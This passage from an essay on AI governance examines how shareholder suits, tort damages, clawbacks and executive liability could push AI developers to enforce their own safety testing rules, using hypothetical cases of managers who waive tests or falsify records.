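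Shareholder suits are less likely at private companies, though Blue Bell was private when Jack Marchand sued. At a private AI developer, many shareholders are employees, who would be suing their own bosses, or investors who want fast releases and can complain directly to the chief executive. A public offering brings in shareholders with fewer reasons not to sue.

Since May 2025, Texas has allowed its listed companies to block most small shareholders from bringing derivative suits by requiring a stake of up to 3 percent. Tesla adopted that limit within days. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent is $30 billion. SpaceX, as a listed Texas company, can set the same threshold.

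Nevada has no such threshold but makes directors and officers harder to hold liable, because a plaintiff must prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. This protection applies unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and it covers officers even when the company itself sues. A Delaware company could sue the chief executive in variant C for gross negligence over the impossible deadline, but in Nevada the same executive would probably not be liable if the deadline broke only an internal rule.

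### What damages can and cannot do

Most of these protections don't help the company when an outsider sues it. If the manager was negligent, the developer still owes the damaged business its $40 million, regardless of the developer's charter or where it is incorporated. Good paperwork also helps less here than in an oversight suit, because the victim does not need to prove bad faith.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in tort law because American courts ask what a reasonable company would do. Following industry practice does not always protect a company from liability. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat unfit for its voyage because it lacked a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not carry one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be negligent for letting a manager waive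 a safety test even if every competitor did the same.

The financial pressure is greatest when harm is large enough to notice and small enough to pay for. A developer worth $100 billion that caused $500 billion of harm would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and any further damage would cost its shareholders nothing. Damages are therefore least effective against the disasters that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent. Arlen and Kraakman note that when a company might be unable to pay, a rule that punishes it for failing to take specific precautions can work better than one that applies only after harm occurs.

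### Reforms that would reward enforcement

The main proposals differ in who would pay and what they would have to do to avoid paying.

| Proposal | Who pays | What it rewards | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty-based discounts on high corporate fines | The company | Monitoring, investigating and reporting | Courts must judge whether the monitoring was adequate |
| A duty to keep the board informed of known violations | Directors | Asking for bad news | It does not help if nobody has found the violation |
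| Pay clawbacks | Executives and managers | Care that lasts beyond the launch | The board usually decides whether to use them |
| Personal liability for reckless releases | Executives | Stopping a launch despite its value | It may discourage written warnings |

Under a purely duty-based rule, a company pays only if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. This avoids penalizing companies for looking for misconduct, but a company that meets these duties pays nothing for the harm it still causes. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixed rule, under which fines would start high and fall for companies that meet their duties, but never below the harm divided by the chance of detection. For $40 million of harm and an 80 percent chance of detection, a company that met all its duties would pay $50 million, and one that ignored them would pay more.

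This would be a large change from SB 53, whose maximum fine is a fiftieth of that amount. Judges would also have the difficult task of deciding what counts as adequate monitoring of model evaluations. A legislature could make that decision easier by rewarding specific steps, such as comparing release records with test logs and reporting any false entry within a fixed time.

In a more recent proposal about directors, Arlen argues that the Caremark duty did not deter misconduct because it let directors choose both the compliance system and how to oversee it. Directors who want profits can then study training figures and avoid hearing about actual violations, which they would have to stop. She would require boards to set up procedures for informing them of suspected violations in important areas, and to oversee the resulting investigations. At the hypothetical developer, a monthly slide listing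 completed evaluations would no longer be enough. The directors would also need to see every suspected false entry that staff had found.

Clawbacks reach people whom lawsuits usually miss, and a company can cancel a manager's unvested shares without going to court. The rule should cover executives as well as release managers. An independent committee should apply it, because a chief executive is unlikely to cancel their own shares over a deadline they set.

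Steinbuch (2012), in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior*, objects to holding only the company liable when someone intentionally or recklessly puts an excessively risky product on the market. Executives who personally risked a penalty would have reason to refuse such a launch even if the company expected to profit from it. Britain's named-manager regime for banks goes further, since it can penalize a senior manager for failing to take reasonable steps.

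### Would personal liability silence people?

The best argument against more personal liability is that people would protect themselves by learning less and writing less down. An evaluator might describe a worrying result over the phone, and a vice president might stop asking whether every test had run. Arlen rejects strict liability for directors for a similar reason. She expects it would make them spend too much on prevention and resist detecting violations, reporting them and cooperating. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies disclosed more once suits became harder to bring, which would support this concern if the laws they studied did affect suits.

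Personal liability could also drive away the people a developer most needs. A good candidate for head of safety might refuse a job that came with the risk of ruin but no power to stop a launch, and a less careful candidate might accept it. Delaware's legislature had a similar concern in 1986, when it allowed exculpation clauses partly so that companies could still recruit directors. Insurance had become expensive and hard to find after a court held directors liable for approving a company's sale too hastily. There is little direct evidence on how liability would affect recruitment at AI companies, whose pay might outweigh a modest risk.

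Both concerns are much stronger for penalties on honest mistakes than for penalties on concealment. If people are penalized only for hiding a waiver, falsifying a record or suppressing a warning, their safest course is to tell someone. The vice president in variant B, who heard about the waiver before launch, would then have a reason to report it.
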